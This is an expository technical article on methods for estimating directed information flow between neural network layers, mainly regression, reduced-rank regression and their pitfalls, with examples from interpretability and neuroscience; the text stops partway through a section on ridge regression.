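# Identifying directed information flow between layers of neural networks

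## What it means for information to flow from one layer to another

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages, each of which produces a list of numbers that can be recorded. Identifying directed information flow means using these recordings to work out which patterns at one stage predict patterns at a later stage, and whether anything passes from the first to the second. Most of the methods come from general statistics. Neuroscientists used them to study how pairs of brain areas interact, and other researchers have since applied them to artificial networks. Nearly all of the methods are forms of regression or correlation, which are quick to fit, but it is hard to know what one can conclude from a good fit.

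The phrase "information flow" is ambiguous. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, distinguish two uses of it in neuroscience. Some researchers want to trace how information about a particular message, such as the identity of a tool that a person is looking at, travels through the brain. Others mean only that one area drives another, whatever the content. The paper's theory addresses the first use. A regression of one layer on another does not specify a message, so at best it supports the claim that one layer drives the other. Identifying what information flows requires a separate analysis.

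### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is made of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs one number, its activation. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of units that compute at the same stage, and the ordered list of their activations for a given input is the layer's activation vector. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with the input.

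In a feedforward network, the layers follow one another without loops. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ the matrix of weights leading out of it and $f$ the simple function, then $h_{\ell+1} = f(W_\ell h_\ell)$. A recurrent network processes its input one time step at a time, and a layer's activations at one step depend partly on activations at the previous step, including its own. Two layers can therefore influence each other, which is impossible in a feedforward network.

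The transformer, the design behind current language models, needs a little more explanation. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. An attention layer, made of several "heads" working in parallel, moves information between positions. An MLP layer, which is a small feedforward network, then works on each position separately. Each of these layers "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix and "writes" by adding its result back in. The stream at position $i$ is therefore an exact sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

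$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where the first two terms encode the token and its position and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever the earlier component $c$ added. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, $x_i$ has 768 entries. Because layers only ever add, the stream late in the model contains a copy of the stream early on, and the one will usually predict the other quite well even if the layers in between did nothing of interest.

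### Prediction, wiring and intervention

The statement that information flows from a source layer, whose activations serve as predictors, to a target layer, whose activations they predict, could mean any of three things. The prediction claim is that, across many inputs, source activity can be used to predict target activity. The wiring claim is that a path of nonzero weights leads from source to target. The intervention claim is that changing the source by hand and letting the rest of the computation run changes the target. Writers easily confuse these claims, but even a very small network can show that they differ.

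Let the inputs $u$ and $v$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, decided by separate coin tosses. The source layer has three units, $s_1 = u$, $s_2 = u$ and $s_3 = v$, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ are always equal. A middle layer copies these values, with $m_1 = s_1$, $m_2 = s_1$, $m_3 = s_2$ and $m_4 = s_3$. The target layer has three units, defined by the formulas below, and we want to know how each one relates to $s_1$.

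| Target unit | Value on real inputs | Does $s_1$ predict it? | Path of weights from $s_1$? | Does it move if one changes $s_1$ by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1 = m_3$ | $u$ | yes, perfectly | no | no |
| $t_2 = m_1 - m_3 + m_4$ | $v$ | no | yes | yes |
| $t_3 = m_1 - m_2 + m_4$ | $v$ | no | yes | no |

The value of $s_1$ predicts $t_1$ but does not affect it. Because $t_1$ gets its value from $s_2$, setting $s_1$ to 100 leaves $t_1$ unchanged. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, warn of the same problem in brains, where a fitted link between two areas may come from a third area that feeds both, or from signals running in the opposite direction. They therefore consider their field's term "communication subspace" misleading.

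No information flows from $s_1$ to $t_3$, although two paths connect them, because the paths cancel whatever value $s_1$ takes. Exact cancellation is contrived, but near-cancellation occurs in trained networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a feature in a one-layer transformer that responds mainly to newlines. (A feature here is, roughly, a pattern that a second, fitted model picks out of the MLP layer.) Token position's total contribution to this feature is nearly constant, even though the feature's largest positive incoming weights come from position and so suggest that position controls it. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and plotting the two contributions against each other gives a slope of $-0.993$.

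On every real input, $t_2$ equals $v$, so $s_1$ doesn't help predict it. Yet adding 1 to $s_1$ by hand adds 1 to $t_2$. This influence doesn't show up in prediction because $s_2$ offsets it on every input the network normally gets, but $s_2$ doesn't offset a change made by hand. An intervention can therefore detect influence that prediction misses, but only where the wiring gives the change a path to travel along.

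The activations of $t_2$ and $t_3$ agree on every input, but only one of them responds to $s_1$, and no analysis of the recorded activity alone can tell which. Venkatesh and colleagues correspondingly distinguish observational measures, which need only a sample of the system's activity, from interventional ones, which need the ability to change the system.

All three claims are true of this network's two layers taken whole. But for a single unit or, more generally, a direction (a weighted combination of units), one claim can be true while another is false. These methods return directions, so considering only whole layers doesn't help much.

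Prediction also has no direction, because $t_1$ predicts $s_1$ exactly as well as $s_1$ predicts $t_1$. Amblard and Michel (2010) make the same criticism of mutual information, a very general measure of dependence that is symmetric in the two signals, in *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs*. In an ordinary regression of one layer on another, the direction comes from an ordering assumption, which is the analyst's prior decision that influence runs from the source to the target. A feedforward architecture justifies this assumption, but a brain or a recurrent network requires some other justification.

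### Why estimate flow when the weights are on file

Anyone with access to an artificial network's weights can calculate connections between its layers by multiplying matrices, without estimating them from activity. Elhage and colleagues define the "virtual weights" between two layers of a transformer as the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. These can link layers any distance apart. Wang took a similar approach, scoring every possible pair of components in several models by how closely the directions that one writes match the directions that the other reads. Scoring the roughly 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

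The resulting map is somewhat related to activity. Pairs of neurons with closely matched directions (a cosine of at least 0.5) had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, against 0.03 for random pairs. The difference is clear, but a correlation of 0.31 means that two neurons share only about a tenth of their variance. Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic", which seems right.

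*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so any component can influence any component downstream. Potential connectivity between an earlier layer and a later one is therefore nearly always present, and establishing it rules out very little.

In a small transformer, Turner and colleagues found that the size of a weight only sometimes separates the connections that matter from the rest. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the model's next-token predictions favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. In that example, the median weight was about a third the size of the largest, while the median effect on the model's output was 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect. Across the whole model, deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised prediction error by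 about 0.01 nats, compared with an error of about 3.33 at the end of training. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were the useful ones. One can't tell from the weights alone which kind of case one is looking at. The team chose a model of 2.9 million parameters so that these computationally demanding measurements would be possible.

Virtual weights also omit parts of the model's computation. The model computes each attention head's pattern, which determines how much each position draws on each earlier one, anew for every input instead of storing it as a weight. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds that a virtual weight covers only the part of the residual stream between one component's write and another's read, while the nonlinear steps happen inside the components. If a unit's ReLU outputs zero on every real text, no information passes through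 that unit, whatever its weights.

A more radical response is to train networks whose connections are easy to interpret from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by holding most weights at zero, and finds circuits that people can follow. The resulting models are somewhat less capable, and keeping the circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. In ordinary networks, the weights determine what information could pass between two layers, but learning what does pass requires looking at activity on real inputs.

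Neuroscientists mostly don't know the wiring of the networks they study, and they record only a sample of the cells. One data set that Wu and Pillow reanalyse, for example, has 111 neurons from V1 and 37 from V2, two neighbouring areas of the visual cortex. Neuroscientists' terms for connectivity are close to the three claims. Structural connectivity means physical links, functional connectivity means statistical dependence, and effective connectivity has more than one definition. Amblard and Michel describe it as functional connectivity with a direction added, which is still a kind of prediction. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines it as the influence that one neural system exerts over another, which is much closer to the intervention claim. According to *Is functional brain connectivity atypical in autism?*, a review of brain-recording studies,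 researchers often use "connectivity" alone for any of these, although the different measures can agree surprisingly little. Artificial networks are easier to study because one can record every unit, inspect every weight and check a claimed flow by changing the source.

### The algebra that the methods share

Run a network on $T$ inputs and stack the source layer's activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one row per sample and one column per unit. Do the same for the target layer to get $Y$. For the small network above, one run on each combination of $u$ and $v$ gives

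$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

**Covariance** measures how two units vary together. Every column here has mean zero, so the covariance matrix of the source layer is $X^\top X / T$. In the example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ have covariance 1, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ have covariance 0.

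**The least-squares map** is the matrix $W$ that makes the prediction $XW$ as close as possible to $Y$, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

In the example the inverse doesn't exist, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ are identical and any split of the credit between them fits equally well. Dropping $s_2$ fixes that and gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

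with one row for $s_1$ and one for $s_3$. The fit is perfect. It also has a weight of 1 from $s_1$ to $t_1$, where the network has no path at all, and a weight of 0 from $s_1$ to $t_2$, where the path has weight 1. Regression weights are not network weights, even when the prediction is flawless.

**Held-out $R^2$** is the share of the target's variation that the map accounts for in samples that played no part in the fitting:

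$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction for sample $t$ and $\bar{y}$ the average target vector. Squared errors of 20 against a total variation of 100 give an $R^2$ of 0.8. Holding samples out matters a great deal with wide layers. Given 768 source units and only 500 samples, least squares can generally reproduce any target exactly, pure noise included. On fresh samples of that noise the same map will score around zero or below, and a negative score means that guessing the average would have done better.

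**Rank** is the number of independent directions in a matrix. $X$ has three columns but rank 2, because the second column repeats the first. Weight matrices also have a rank. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* models a rat's auditory and prefrontal cortex as two recurrent networks joined by low-rank connections, so only a few patterns in either network can reach the other. Matrices of recorded activity seldom have exactly reduced rank, but they often come close. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) finds that in a network 1,024 units wide, about 250 directions hold at least 99% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the activations passed between successive sections.

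**Singular value decomposition** (SVD) makes "close" precise. It factors any matrix as $A = USV^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular directions and the diagonal of $S$ contains the singular values, which give the strength of each pair of directions, from largest to smallest. Keeping the $r$ largest and discarding the rest gives the rank-$r$ matrix nearest to $A$ in squared error. Reduced-rank regression applies the same idea to the predictions of a least-squares map. The singular values of $X$ are about 2.83, 2 and 0. The zero corresponds to the difference $s_1 - s_2$, a direction in which the activity never varies. Because $t_2$ depends on exactly that difference, more data from the same inputs would not reveal the dependence. In the network 1,024 units wide, more than 770 directions share at most 1% of the energy. A regression has very little variation to learn from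 in any of them, even if changing the activity in that direction would strongly affect the later layers.

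## Choosing the source, the target and the time axis

Before fitting anything, an analyst has to decide which activations go into the matrices $X$ and $Y$, what each row represents, what to subtract from each column and how to divide the rows between training and test data. The last decision alone can reverse a ranking of layers. The analyst must also decide which layer is the source, and comparing the fits in the two directions can't determine this.

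### Three meanings of "later"

In a feedforward network, depth serves as the time axis. Layer 5 is later than layer 3 because the network computes it from layer 3, through layer 4. Nothing has to change over clock time, so the input can be a still photograph.

Language models have a second axis, token position. Write $h_{\ell,i}$ for the activation vector that layer $\ell$ produces at position $i$. In GPT-2 and most other models that generate text, attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones, so $h_{\ell,i}$ can influence $h_{m,j}$ only if $m > \ell$ and $j \geq i$. For example, layer 5's activations at position 7 may predict its activations at position 8 well, but no path of weights leads from one to the other, because layer 5 takes its input from layer 4, not from its own outputs at earlier positions. The two vectors are similar because they depend on the same lower layers.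 When the model writes its own text, however, each token it generates becomes the next input, so even the last layer at position 7 can influence the first layer at position 8, though only through the choice of token.

Other models don't process text in order. RoBERTa, for example, attends to future tokens as well as past ones. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* classes unmasked attention, standard convolutions and bidirectional recurrence (which also runs through the sequence from its end) as non-causal for this reason. Masked or one-way versions would fix the problem but perform somewhat worse. In a non-causal model, position 8 comes after position 7 in the text but not in the computation, so only depth can justify an order.

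In a recurrent network, the time axis is the sequence of steps, so the activations at step 10 come after those at step 9. A network with several layers usually updates the lower ones first within each step, so the order of updates matters too. If a higher layer also feeds back into a lower one, each layer updates after the other at some point, so neither is always the source.

Neuroscientists have to construct their time steps by averaging activity over short intervals. Wu and Pillow advise making these intervals as long as possible without exceeding the timescale on which the signals fluctuate. They also suggest offsetting the two areas' activity by a lag if signals take time to travel between them. Semedo and colleagues, whose V1 and V2 data Wu and Pillow reanalyse, used 100-millisecond intervals. An artificial network has exact steps, so averaging is optional.

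### What counts as one sample

Each row of $X$ and the matching row of $Y$ must come from the same run of the network. For an image classifier, the natural choice is one image per row. Text gives many more rows, one per token, but these rows are far from independent.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, projected a token's activation vector onto the vectors of the tokens before it. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that is automatic, since any 500 vectors will capture about a quarter of the variance of a random vector with 2,000 entries. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a cleaner comparison. In two language models, they found that after a feature became active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for some time. The alignment faded more slowly in real documents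 than in sequences stitched together from sentences of different documents. So part of the resemblance between tokens comes from sharing a document, not just from sharing a sentence.

Splitting the rows at random into training and test data causes trouble when tokens from the same document are similar. For example, 100 documents of 500 tokens each give matrices with 50,000 rows, but only 100 independent examples of a topic if the topic stays the same throughout each document. If a random 80% of the tokens go into the training data, almost every test token will have neighbours from its own document there. A map from 768 source units can then use differences between documents in the source to predict each document's average in the target. It will do well on the test tokens but may fail on a new document.

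The effect can be large when language models are used to predict brain activity. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed brain scans of people reading short passages, using the layers of GPT2-XL as predictors. The early and late layers predicted best when sentences were split at random between training and test sets, but the middle layers predicted best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of $-0.93$ in one experiment and $-0.76$ in the other.

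The team then built a predictor with no linguistic content. They gave each sentence its own column, with a 1 for that sentence and 0 elsewhere, and smoothed the values within each passage. This made sentences from the same passage look alike, with no overlap between passages. Under random splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL. It also accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second. It would be useless if whole passages were held out, because the columns for a test passage contain only zeros in the training data.

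Brain scans respond slowly, which makes neighbouring sentences look more alike than they otherwise would, so these figures may not carry over to a regression of one layer on another. The same mechanism applies there, though, because activations also persist over time. An easy remedy is to assign whole documents, or whole trials of a recurrent network, to either training or testing, and to do the same with any data used to tune the fit.

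Pooling tokens into sentences reduces the dependence between rows, but summing the activations over each sentence can make the result depend on sentence length. Feghhi and colleagues summed activations this way and found that even an untrained GPT2-XL predicted brain activity. The model's nonlinear steps give activations a positive average, so the sum grows with the number of words. Sentence length and position explained all the brain activity that the untrained model had predicted. Two layers summed this way would presumably predict each other partly because long sentences give large sums in both. Summing also erases the order of tokens within the sentence.

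### What to subtract before fitting

The usual first step is to subtract each unit's average over all the rows. A ReLU's output is never negative, so its average can be well above zero, and without this step a map's score includes how well it predicts that average. Wu and Pillow point out that leaving the averages in generally raises the map's rank by one, and that the variance it explains then includes the squared averages. They see nothing wrong with this in principle, but the explained variance is then a different quantity.

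Subtracting a separate average for each condition is a bigger change. Semedo and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average response at each moment after the stimulus appeared. This left the fluctuations from one presentation to the next, and their map described how fluctuations in V1 predicted those in V2. According to Wu and Pillow, this makes sense if one assumes that information about the stimulus reaches V2 without passing through V1. If the information does pass through V1, the subtraction removes part of the flow the analysis is meant to find.

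The procedure doesn't transfer directly to artificial networks. With random elements such as dropout switched off, a network returns the same activations every time it gets the same input. Subtracting the average for each input would leave only zeros, so the conditions have to be groups of different inputs, such as image classes, languages or token positions.

The choice of which average to subtract can change the score a lot. For example, let $c$ be $+1$ for pictures of dogs and $-1$ for pictures of cats, in equal numbers. A source unit has activation $s = 3c + n$ and a target unit has $t = 3c + m$, where $n$ and $m$ are independent of $c$ and of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the overall average leaves each unit with variance 10 and the pair with covariance 9, so $R^2 = 9^2/(10 \times 10) = 0.81$. Subtracting the average for each class leaves only $n$ and $m$, and $R^2$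 falls to 0. Both scores are correct, because the source predicts whether the target is processing a dog or a cat, but differences in the source between pictures of the same class don't help predict the target. The drop can't be read as a share of flow lost, because the two scores have different denominators (a target variance of 10 in the first case and 1 in the second).

One can also fit a separate map for each condition, as Semedo and colleagues did for each stimulus orientation. This suits ReLU networks, because the linear relation between two layers changes with the set of active units. It may also suit language models. Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between tokens depend on the tokens' positions in the text, and that activations occupy more dimensions as the text goes on. A single map fitted to all positions may therefore average over several relations.

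However, separate maps make the connection look simpler than it is. If ten image classes each use one direction of source activity, and all ten directions and their targets are independent, each separate map has rank 1 but a joint map needs rank 10. Wu and Pillow caution that brain data can likewise have few dimensions in every condition but many overall. They don't think any of these choices is the correct one, and ask only that researchers discuss what their choice implies.

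### Why swapping the roles does not reveal direction

We can't tell which layer is the source by fitting maps from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $X$ and choosing the direction that fits better.

With one unit on each side, the two fits are always equally good. Let $x$ and $y$ have mean zero, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\kappa$. The best slope for predicting $y$ is $\kappa/\sigma_x^2$, so the prediction has variance $\kappa^2/\sigma_x^2$. As a share of the variance of $y$, that is

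$$R^2 = \frac{\kappa^2}{\sigma_x^2\,\sigma_y^2}.$$

Exchanging $x$ and $y$ leaves the formula as it was. (On held-out data the two estimates will differ slightly, by chance.)

With more units, the fits can differ, but the difference does not indicate the direction of flow. In each row of the following table, the true flow runs from $X$ to $Y$. The signals $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent with unit variance, and in the last row $a$ is normally distributed.

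| Source $X$ | Target $Y$ | $R^2$ predicting $Y$ from $X$ | $R^2$ predicting $X$ from $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$ | $a$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a$ | $(a, c)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $a$ | $(\mathrm{ReLU}(a), \mathrm{ReLU}(-a))$ | 0.73 | 1 |

In the first case the target copies $a$ and ignores $b$, so the source predicts the target perfectly, while the target predicts only one of the source's two units. In the second case the target copies $a$ and gets $c$ from elsewhere, so the source explains half of the target's variance and the target explains all of the source's. Choosing the direction with the better fit would therefore give the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. The comparison only detects which side has more variation that the other lacks. It also depends on scale. Giving $c$ a standard deviation of 3 would cut the forward score in the second case from 0.5 to 0.1 without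 changing what the source sends.

A linear fit can predict the source from the target better than the target from the source, even in a plain feedforward network with the whole source layer recorded. Recording the whole layer should rule out the second case, because nothing reaches the target from elsewhere, but the third case needs no outside signal. There the source determines the target completely, but a straight line fits a ReLU imperfectly, which gives the forward score of 0.73. In the other direction, subtracting the second target unit from the first recovers $a$ exactly.

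Backward fits are useful for measuring how much information a layer preserves about its input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests how much of a layer's input a decoder can recover from the layer's output. The result depends on the architecture, since a narrow layer or a ReLU can destroy information, and on the effect of training. The direction of the computation is known from the start, so the fit doesn't have to establish it.

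The same problem occurs in real data. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image-recognition networks with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. Predictions from one monkey to another were equally good in both directions. No signal passes between a network and a monkey, so the difference between their predictions can't reflect a direction of flow. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar takes it to mean that the networks rely partly on strategies that the brain may not use.

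The asymmetry can even change with how the network is trained. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a training penalty that concentrated a layer's variance in fewer directions. The share of the layer's variance that macaque neurons could predict rose from 12% to as much as 29%, while prediction in the usual direction, from network to neurons, got modestly worse. Among the fifth of units that the neurons predicted best, the asymmetry reversed, with 45% from neurons to network and 37% from network to neurons. Selecting units by how well the neurons predict them makes this reversal more likely, but the overall shift doesn't depend on the selection.

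The reverse mistake is also possible, because influence can be lopsided while prediction is nearly even. In *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices*, Saiki-Ishikawa, Agrios and colleagues (2025) used light to silence one of two motor areas in mice while recording from the other. Silencing the premotor area changed firing in the primary motor area more than silencing the primary motor area changed premotor firing. The team then tested pairs of neurons for Granger causality, which is present when one neuron's past firing improves a prediction of the other's firing based on that other neuron's own past. They estimated that the premotor neuron helped predict the primary motor neuron in 60% of pairs, and that the reverse was true in 69%. Two other measures were also nearly equal in both directions. These were tests of single neurons, so whole populations could behave differently,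 and a separate analysis of delayed patterns did find the premotor area leading more often.

### Measures that are directed in name

Some measures are called "directed" because they treat the source and target differently. Karimi and Orlandi (2026) introduced one such measure, Reduced Rank Connectivity, at a neuroscience conference. It uses reduced-rank regression to predict a target area's activity from a few directions of source activity, and defines the strength of the connection as the total predictable activity. They applied it to recordings from six visual areas of the cortex and parts of the thalamus and hippocampus in 54 mice doing a visual task.

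The measure is directed only in that exchanging source and target can change its value. This is the same asymmetry as in the table, and it is no better as evidence of which area drives which. Cortical areas were easier to predict than subcortical ones, but this could simply mean that cortical areas share more of their activity with the others. The measure also differed significantly from structural connectivity, and it changed depending on whether the mice were performing the task or passively watching a replay. That makes it a reasonable measure of how much activity two areas share in a given state, which is how Karimi and Orlandi describe most of their results.

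*Uncovering Dynamic Neural Information Flow with Continuous-Time Weighted Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Xue, Morton and colleagues, 2026) also applies reduced-rank regression to two layers of V1, and reports that visual input induces a "directional, feedforward pattern" from the input layer to the superficial one. This direction is anatomically plausible, since the input layer projects to the superficial layers. A change in fit between viewing conditions can show that the relation between the layers depends on the stimulus. But only the anatomy supports calling the pattern "feedforward", because the regression would return a map whichever layer was chosen as the source.

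Wu and Pillow themselves suggest swapping the labels to characterise flow in the opposite direction, which is fine as long as the analyst has other grounds for believing in flow that way. Three small models make their warning about common input and reverse signals exact. All the signals and noise terms are normally distributed with mean zero, and the noise is independent of the signals:

- **$X$ drives $Y$:** $x$ has variance 1, and $y = 0.8x + e$, where $e$ has variance 0.36.
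- **$Y$ drives $X$:** $y$ has variance 1, and $x = 0.8y + e$, where $e$ has variance 0.36.
- **A third signal drives both:** $z$ has variance 1, $x = \sqrt{0.8}\,z + e_1$ and $y = \sqrt{0.8}\,z + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent with variance 0.2.

In every model, $x$ and $y$ have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.64 in both directions. The models produce the same distribution of recordings, so no amount of data on $x$ and $y$ could distinguish them. With other distributions, the models' recordings might differ in finer details, but least squares would miss these because it uses only variances and covariances.

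Kass, Bong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identification of interacting neural populations* that inferring the direction of influence from a correlation requires additional information. In neuroscience that information is mostly timing, and they advise reading most of the resulting directions as predictive, not causal. In a feedforward network, if the source is the earlier layer, the architecture rules out influence from the target back to the source, but it doesn't rule out a common input that drives both. For example, two attention heads in a transformer can both respond to the same token's embedding. The earlier head's output will then predict the later one's even if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one wrote.

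## Fitting a low-rank map from source to target

A least-squares map between two layers of 768 units has 589,824 weights, which is a lot to estimate, and the fitted matrix doesn't readily show whether the target depends on every direction of source activity or only a few. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) addresses both problems by limiting the rank of the map. Wu and Pillow trace the method to a 1975 paper by A. J. Izenman. Neuroscientists adopted it much later. Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) used it in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* to argue that V1 and V2 interact through only a few dimensions of V1 activity.

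### The estimator

Let the source have $m$ units and the target $n$. Any map of rank $r$ factors as $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ has $m$ rows, $V$ has $n$ rows and both have $r$ columns. $U$ reduces each source vector to $r$ numbers, and $V$ spreads those numbers over the target units. The columns of $U$ span the predictive subspace, the few directions of source activity that the map uses. The directions perpendicular to this subspace are the private dimensions, and changes in source activity along them don't affect the prediction. For two layers of 768 units, a map of rank 10 has 15,260 free parameters, under 3% of the number in a full-rank map.

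RRR chooses the $U$ and $V$ that minimise the total squared error over all samples and target units,

$$\lVert Y - XUV^\top \rVert^2 .$$

The solution takes three steps:

1. Compute the least-squares map $\hat{W} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$ and its predictions $\hat{Y} = X\hat{W}$.
2. Take the top $r$ eigenvectors of $\hat{Y}^\top \hat{Y}$ as the columns of a matrix $V_r$. Apart from a factor of $T$, this is the covariance matrix of the predictions, and its eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions in target space along which the predictions vary most.
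3. Project the least-squares map onto those directions, which gives $\hat{W}_{\mathrm{RRR}} = \hat{W}V_rV_r^\top$. The two factors are $U = \hat{W}V_r$ and $V = V_r$.

There is no iterative search, and a single eigenvector calculation yields the solution for every rank at once, so trying many ranks costs little.

To see why the steps work, take rank one, where the map is $uv^\top$ for a source direction $u$ and a target direction $v$. We can fix the length of $v$ at 1, because $u$ can absorb any scaling. Expanding the squared error gives

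$$\lVert Y - Xuv^\top \rVert^2 = \lVert Y \rVert^2 - 2u^\top X^\top Y v + u^\top X^\top X u .$$

For a given $v$, setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $X^\top X u = X^\top Y v$, so $u = \hat{W}v$. Substituting this back leaves

$$\lVert Y \rVert^2 - v^\top \hat{Y}^\top \hat{Y} v .$$

The second term is the sum of squares of the predictions along $v$. The error is smallest when this term is largest, which happens when the unit vector $v$ is the top eigenvector of $\hat{Y}^\top \hat{Y}$. For a higher rank $r$, the same argument applies to $r$ perpendicular target directions.

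The geometry gives another way to see this. The least-squares errors $Y - \hat{Y}$ are uncorrelated with every source unit, so for any map $W$ the total error splits into two parts:

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 = \lVert Y - \hat{Y} \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{Y} - XW \rVert^2 .$$

The first part does not depend on $W$, so minimising the error means finding the low-rank map whose predictions are closest to the least-squares predictions. This is not generally the map whose weights are closest to the least-squares weights.

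The factors $U$ and $V$ are not unique. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $L$, $UL$ and $V(L^{-1})^\top$ give the same map. By convention, the steps above choose the version in which the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and ordered by predicted variance. The data determine the predictive subspace but not the particular columns that span it, so the first columns of two fitted maps may differ even when their subspaces are the same.

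### Two channels, one of which has to go

It is tempting to skip the eigenvectors of the predictions and apply a singular value decomposition directly to $\hat{W}$, keeping its $r$ largest singular values. A small example shows why this gives a different answer. A source and a target have two units each, with

$$y_1 = 2x_1 + e_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + e_2 .$$

The four signals on the right are independent. The source units $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variances 1 and 9, as do the noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$. With plenty of data, the least-squares map recovers the weights 2 and 1. The target units have variances $4 + 1 = 5$ and $9 + 9 = 18$, which sum to 23. The source accounts for 4 of the first and 9 of the second, so the full map has an $R^2$ of $13/23$, or about 0.57.

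A rank-one map can keep only one of the channels. The next table includes a third method, principal components regression, which finds the source directions with the largest variance and then regresses the target on those alone.

| Method | What it compares | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | $R^2$ at rank one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating $\hat{W}$ | squared weight | 4 | 1 | $4/23 \approx 0.17$ |
| Principal components regression | source variance | 1 | 9 | $9/23 \approx 0.39$ |
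| RRR | squared weight × source variance | 4 | 9 | $9/23 \approx 0.39$ |

Each channel contributes variance to the target equal to its squared weight times the variance of its source. Channel 1 has twice the weight of channel 2, which counts fourfold, but channel 2's source has nine times the variance. Truncation ranks channels by weight alone, so it drops channel 2, the more useful one. Wu and Pillow illustrate the same case without noise and prove that truncation and RRR agree when the source varies equally in every direction. Layers of trained networks, like those of the 1,024-unit-wide network described earlier, usually vary far more in some directions than in others. Truncation is especially risky for such layers because least squares estimates the weights of low-variance directions poorly, so a large weight may be mostly estimation error.

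Principal components regression gets the right answer here by luck, since it chooses its directions without using the target. If the second weight is 0.1 instead of 1, $x_2$ contributes only 0.09 to a total target variance of 14.09. Principal components regression still keeps $x_2$, and its $R^2$ drops to 0.006, while RRR switches to channel 1 and achieves an $R^2$ of 0.28.

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, predicted the brain activity of people listening to speech from the layers of several language models. To recover nearly all of the predictive performance, RRR needed tens of dimensions (20 on average in one data set), or about 1–3% of the layer's width, while principal components generally needed hundreds. The directions in which a language model's activations vary most were therefore a poor guide to the directions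 that predicted brain activity. The same could easily be true when predicting a later layer of the same model, but that would need its own test.

RRR also depends on the scale of the target units. The $R^2$ used here pools squared errors over all target units, as does the score in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, so units with large variance count for more. Dividing $y_1$ and $y_2$ by their standard deviations changes their predicted variances from 4 and 9 to 0.8 and 0.5, and RRR then keeps channel 1. Canonical correlation analysis ranks channel 1 first whatever the scaling. If a few units in a layer have much larger variances than the rest, a low-rank map fitted to the raw activations will mostly describe those few. Whether that is desirable depends on whether large activations in that layer matter more to later computation, so fitting the map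 to both raw and standardized activations is worthwhile.

### Ridge: shrinking the weights as well

Limiting the rank reduces overfitting, but the method still starts from the least-squares map, which can be very noisy. Ridge RRR adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\lVert Y - XUV^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert^2 .$$

With the columns of $V$ perpendicular and of length 1, penalising $U$ is the same as penalising the whole map. The steps barely change. One computes the ridge map

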